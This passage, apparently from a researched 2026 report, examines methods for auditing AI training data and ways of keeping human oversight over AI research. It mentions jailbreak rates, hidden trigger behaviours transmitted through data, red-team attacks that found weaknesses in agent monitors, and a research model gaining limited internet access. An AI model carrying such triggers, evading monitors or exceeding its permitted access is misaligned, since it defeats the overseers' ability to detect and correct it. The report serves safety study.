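Michael's lists had a 72-point effect on German answers with the clean lists and no effect without them. Someone who reads only *A* misses two of the three things that determine the answer. The experiments with Wikipedia and filtered web text showed that the value of data for improving capabilities also depends on the mixture.

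### Tracing behaviour back to examples

If a model behaves badly, developers can try to calculate which training examples were responsible. They usually do this with gradients, which *DsDm* also used to select useful passages. Suppose learning from one example would push two parameters by (2, −1), and moving them by (3, 1) makes the bad behaviour more likely. The example's score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so it probably contributed. Influence functions refine such scores by correcting for how sensitive the model's overall error is to changes in each direction.

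Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked these scores by experiment. They removed all the sentences they could find with a given property, trained a second model without them and confirmed which behaviour had disappeared. They then counted how many of the ten sentences the method ranked highest in the full model had that property. The share was up to 86 per cent for a grammatical pattern found in sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 35 per cent for facts, such as which city is a country's capital.

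The low figure for facts may be due as much to people's expectations as to the method. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)* describes an experiment that removed every document annotated as supporting a set of 50 facts. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 points. Removing the documents that several tracing methods ranked highest lowered it by more than 15 points. The documents a person would pick were often not the ones the model depended on.

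Tracing can find harmful data that a reader misses. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. The scoring took about an hour on eight high-end processors. They removed the highest-scoring fifth and trained several small models on the rest. A standard jailbreak succeeded against one of them 37 per cent of the time, compared with 47.7 per cent after training on the full dataset. When they instead removed the fifth that a language model judged least safe from reading the examples, the jailbreak succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time.

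But in another study, reading worked better. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, mixed 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with as many ordinary conversations, then used a tracing method to predict how removing groups of examples would change the model. The predictions correlated at 0.87 with the measured effects on the ten groups used to develop the method, but at −0.05 on 20 new groups. The test was noisy, and even the true labels for bad advice predicted the effects little better. Reading did better in a practical comparison, where each method ranked the examples and the worst 685 were checked. When a language model read the text, 684 of its 685 were bad advice, compared with 526 for the tracing method. Scoring the data with all the tracing methods took 11.7 hours on one high-end processor, while using the language model cost a few dollars.

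A competent reader can spot the bad medical advice in one study, but most of the Tulu examples removed in the other looked harmless. Tracing also requires a developer to describe the bad behaviour, or collect examples of it, before looking for its source, so the method is of little use against a problem that nobody suspects.

Finding the training examples linked to a model's bad habit may not be enough to fix the habit. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed examples linked to particular habits, such as heavy use of bold type, and found that most of the habits barely changed. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests one reason. The researchers removed two unwanted behaviours from a version of Google's Gemini by having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts, but dropping the same prompts did not work.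 The behaviours seem to have come from the model that wrote the original answers, and its remaining answers could still pass them on.

### Trial runs

The most direct way to test new data for usefulness and side effects is to do trial training runs with and without it and compare the results. This takes little computing for small models. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning models with 12 and 14 billion parameters took between half an hour and about two hours on one processor.

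Large models cost much more, so developers would prefer to try a small sample of the data or a smaller model, but either can hide the effect. For one hundredth of Clarke and colleagues' mixture, with 50 of Michael's lists and 1,000 clean ones, their formula gives an *L* of 0.03 instead of 0.76. In their experiments, one model needed about 500 of Michael's lists before it learned the trait, even with 100,000 clean ones. Testing the new data without the rest of the mixture would also miss the effect.

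A trial on a smaller stand-in model could miss subliminal learning because the stand-in doesn't share the final model's starting parameters. Stand-ins are more useful for detecting other effects. Reddy and colleagues used a model of only 0.6 billion parameters to choose which examples to remove, and removing them made larger models from three families safer. Paulo and colleagues found that one model's scores helped identify the advice most harmful to another model, though less well than the second model's own scores. Passing a trial on a different model is therefore some evidence that the data is safe, but a trial on the real starting model with the full mixture is considerably better.

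### Testing the trained model

Developers can test a model after training, but the test has to measure the right thing. Training on Epifano's dataset of bad medical advice changed the model's score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, by less than a third of a point, but the quality rating of the medical answers it wrote in its own words fell from 93 to below 40 out of 100. A developer who ran only the exam would have concluded that the training had done no harm.

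Triggers are harder to find by testing. Clarke and colleagues' student was indistinguishable from a normal model until somebody mentioned Michael. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a trigger, and a developer tests the model on 1,120 random requests, the number of answers Epifano collected from each model. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is 0.9999¹¹²⁰, or about 89 per cent. Larger random tests help, but a developer who knows what was unusual about the training data can search more efficiently, for example by writing test prompts that include a name, template or instruction found in only one part of the mixture. Reading the data can therefore suggest what to test, even if it can't predict the result.

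### Looking inside the model

Wang and colleagues tried to predict the effect of data without training on it. They ran the examples through the original model, averaged its internal activity, added that average back while the model answered questions, and recorded how its preferences changed. The datasets contained hidden preferences, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o reading the text detected any of them. The table gives the share of one model's answers that named each favourite.

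| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The panda forecast took about seven and a half minutes, compared with 42 minutes for the training run. Two of the four forecasts were close, one greatly underestimated the change, and one predicted a change in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, so a reviewer who didn't already know the answer would probably do worse. The method might serve as a quick first warning, but a reassuring forecast would be only weak evidence that the training data is safe to use.

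Madl found a check that worked very well in small digit-recognising networks but had no reliable equivalent in language models. In the small networks, comparing the student's first training step with the teacher's change predicted how much would transfer, with a correlation of about 0.95. In language models, sycophancy passed from teacher to student at 63 per cent of its original strength, and four kinds of audit missed it. Epifano found an internal direction that made a model's advice more reckless, but using it to separate bad training examples from harmless ones worked only slightly better than chance.

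### What reading still catches

Reading remains the easiest way to find faults visible in the text. When Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, an automated safety classifier ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for influence scores. Readers who know enough about the subject can also find wrong answers, leaked test questions and unclear tasks.

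People reviewing training data should also check where it came from. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. A preference that is invisible in a list of numbers may be obvious in the teacher model's conversation, so this would help with subliminal learning unless the tests also missed the trait.

A reader who finds a bad example can also correct it, which can work better than removing it. In Epifano's experiment, 28.5 per cent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned after training on the full mixture. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical advice left the rate at 26.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Replacing that same quarter with correct answers lowered the rate to 19.5 per cent. Another language model wrote the corrections, and fewer than one in a hundred was still clearly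 bad. Developers could not correct examples as confidently on subjects where neither people nor models reliably know the right answer.

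## Which decisions do people still make, and how are they checked?

Somebody still has to approve a dataset, even when reading it doesn't show what a model will learn from it. But having the right to make a decision is different from being able to judge it well. Gholinejad (2026) argues in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* that an AI agent may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer and still have no right to make it, because the people who own a project answer for its costs, risks and obligations to others. On this view, people should keep their authority as models improve, while exercising it takes less effort.

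The authority to approve work gives people little control if they can't judge what they are approving. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. "Led" means that the model completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person can do all of this without understanding the work. Most proposals for keeping people in charge therefore either give them fewer and easier decisions or check that they know enough to make the decisions they have.

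### Choosing the goals and tests

One proposal is for people to choose the goals and tests while agents search for methods, as in the experiments with research agents. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) supports this division, arguing that designing an alignment benchmark is harder to automate than finding which training methods raise the score on it. Agents can already design and run experiments, and may soon be able to find such methods. Designing the benchmark is often the hardest part of the research, and agents have no reliable signal of whether they are making progress on it. If agents can run huge numbers of experiments before they can design good measures, people will more urgently need to specify what they want measured.

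METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are losing control of their most advanced AI agents, has tested whether models can design the measures too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

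METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task. The model made poor choices about which success metrics to focus on and which information to prioritise, but it also solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated before had solved.

The gap seems to be closing. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This rating and the finding that none of the evaluations was useful can both be right if the bar is lower than being useful to METR's own staff. Progress this fast may not stop at the borderline, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish. The scores also depend on human judgement, so METR's researchers could underrate a good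 test of an unfamiliar kind.

Parts of test design could become easier to check, for example if agents practised writing tests on models with planted faults. As with Transluce's assistant, success would be only weak evidence that the agents could find faults nobody had thought to plant, and the practice wouldn't teach them which faults matter most. People will therefore probably hand much of the design work to agents well before they can safely let agents decide what to test for.

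### Approving rules instead of every change

Gholinejad proposes that people approve short, stable records of a project's decisions, and that automatic checks compare every change with those records. The proposal is about software, but developers could also use it for training data. One rule might exclude examples from any model that has failed a particular test for unwanted traits. A person could consider the rule carefully in an hour, and a program could then apply it to a million examples.

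A simple model shows why reading every change stops working. Suppose agents make *r* changes a week, and each change relies on *k* pieces of project knowledge, such as a past decision or an agreement with another team. Each piece is out of date with probability *s*. People can review *c* changes a week, and in the changes they read they catch a share *d* of those that rest on outdated knowledge. Once *r* exceeds *c*, the number that escape review each week is

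escapes = [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ] × (*r* − *cd*)

The table uses Gholinejad's illustrative values (*k* = 5, *s* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.8) and assumes that people can review 100 changes a week. In the last column, an automatic check replaces the human reviewers. It examines every change and catches 90 per cent of those that rest on outdated knowledge.

| Changes per week | Rest on outdated knowledge | Escape human review | Escape the automatic check |
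|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 226 | 208 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 2,262 | 2,244 | 226 |

Some of these changes are right, since an outdated record can still be correct. But human review goes from catching four-fifths of them to fewer than one in a hundred. The automatic check does much better, although it also misses more as the number of changes grows.

The check can't catch a change that follows an outdated rule. Gholinejad examined a sample of 452 of the most popular public code repositories and found that nearly half had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that mentioned locations in its repository, 9.5 to 22 per cent of those locations did not exist, depending on how one reads the references. Gholinejad has built a system to keep such records current but does not report measuring whether it helps.

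Rules for training data are also harder to get right than this example suggests. Autodata's rule for computer science questions failed when applied to law, and Clarke and colleagues' number lists passed on a hidden habit only when mixed with harmless lists. Someone approving a rule for each source separately would have had no warning of that habit. The rules would also have to cover the mixture, and someone would have to train a model to check their effects.

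### Comprehension audits

A further proposal is to test the people who approve the work. In *Comprehension Audits*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up with a poorer understanding of it. Their remedy resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

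1. Auditors, ideally from outside the company, spend an extended period learning how it works. They need expert knowledge of the subject and access to internal code and documents.
2. They choose a contribution to examine, such as a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusions. They pick some at random and others because there are signs that nobody looked closely.
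3. They study the contribution and prepare questions before telling the staff responsible.
4. They call in those staff at short notice, to leave little time for cramming, and question them for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers.
5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer adequately, and must have understood it when the team approved the work.

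The staff can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force until the board rules. How deep the staff's understanding needs to be depends on the subject.

| Subject of the questions | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the software, and the process that led to them | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity, with evidence of proper care |
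| The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole has |

After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company must not release any system that depends on it, or use one internally, until the auditors confirm that somebody understands the contribution. An executive takes responsibility for correcting the failure. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. The company may not discipline individuals, partly because people who fear punishment have more reason to cheat.

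Auditors can't examine everything. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but would often miss a single badly understood dataset.

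Bodkin and colleagues studied whether human attention is falling in open-source AI projects that accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 code changes a quarter. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the earlier rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Yet reviewers formally reviewed about 80 per cent of those other changes, the same share as before. People seem to have kept approving code while paying less attention to each line. However, comments are only a rough guide to attention, and open-source projects may differ from AI companies.

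The last row of the table on required understanding is a serious limitation for training data. A team that had trained a model on number lists carrying a hidden preference for owls could pass the audit by explaining where the lists came from, how it had filtered them and what the evaluations showed. The audits test whether staff know what they did, which is necessary for catching many ordinary mistakes, but perhaps nobody in the field knows what the data will do to the model.

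No company has yet tried the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. They also worry that, with so few companies to audit, auditors would be reluctant to fail one whose cooperation they depend on. They argue that staff need to understand the work even if another AI system could check it faster, because AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody shows that it is adequate. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to automate the checking, which is reasonable where a mistake could be catastrophic but harder to justify for routine work.

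### Do companies already use scalable oversight?

Bodkin and colleagues see their audits as a complement to scalable oversight, which they say no frontier lab is documented as using in production. That depends on how the term is defined. If it means making good use of limited human feedback, as in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, InstructGPT's reward model arguably qualified in 2022, because it extended people's rankings to answers that nobody had ranked. The claim is more plausible if the term means methods such as debate.

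Companies do use automated systems to monitor their agents. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking such systems, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, the latter with an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These systems look for misbehaviour, which is different from helping a person decide whether a difficult answer deserves a reward. Companies may also use debate or similar methods without saying so publicly, so the claim is better evidence that outsiders can't confirm how well these methods work in practice than that nobody has tried them.

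### How OpenAI and Anthropic review their models

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leaders approve or reject safeguards recommended by an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The leaders therefore depend on other people for much of the expert judgement.

OpenAI has since extended its checks to training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be difficult to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous.

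OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current practice. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The halt system lets people reliably act on a decision to stop, but they still have to notice that something is wrong.

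OpenAI is also bringing in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first to work inside the company. The arrangements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR reviews parts of them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. However, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher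 risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assurance that depends on limited capabilities lasts only until the capabilities grow, and they are growing faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said it may imminently meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues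 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already has.

An assurance that covers the amount of progress that used to take six months would expire after three months if progress doubled in speed. METR published its review of the July risk on 20 October, roughly when such an assurance would have run out. In September, it had already published evaluations of two further Anthropic models.

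Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration, though METR could disclose the redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and its own earlier research. It had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR may judge the risks better than anyone else outside the company, but it has no authority to stop the work.

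### Buying time for checks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would require frontier labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site, and would let the government block risky training. To give people more time, a lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A related proposal by Lifland and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, would combine a compulsory delay with limits on computation for research into new capabilities.

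Sixty days would be enough for some useful work. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 took ten business days, and each attack on a monitoring system took three weeks, so checkers could do both and still have several weeks to investigate the results. A deeper investigation might not fit, since METR spent months on its study of acceleration at Anthropic. More time alone won't correct a false assumption that every reviewer shares, so reviewers would need to use the time to run experiments that could prove them wrong.

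The delay would cost less than the full waiting period, because researchers could go on using the older model. If the new model would let them work *m* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days sets them back by

*W* × (1 − 1/*m*)

With *m* = 2, a 90-day wait delays research by 45 days, and with *m* = 10, it delays research by 81. The delay is therefore longest when a new model speeds up research the most, which is also when the model's work most needs checking. Companies would face strong pressure to shorten the wait, and useful products would arrive later. Rivals in countries without such a law could catch up. Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to weaken voluntary checks in the same way, and see rules that bind all competing labs as the strongest protection.

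Others object to the people proposing the rules. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. Large companies can afford assessments and on-site evaluators more easily than small ones, so those requirements could protect established firms if they also applied to smaller developers. This objection applies less to the waiting period, because it would mainly slow companies that already have the strongest models, including Anthropic.

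A waiting period would also depend on capability tests, since someone has to decide whether a new model is "much stronger" than the last. Companies would have an incentive to choose a measure on which the improvement looked small. Even an independent tester might struggle to tell. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do.
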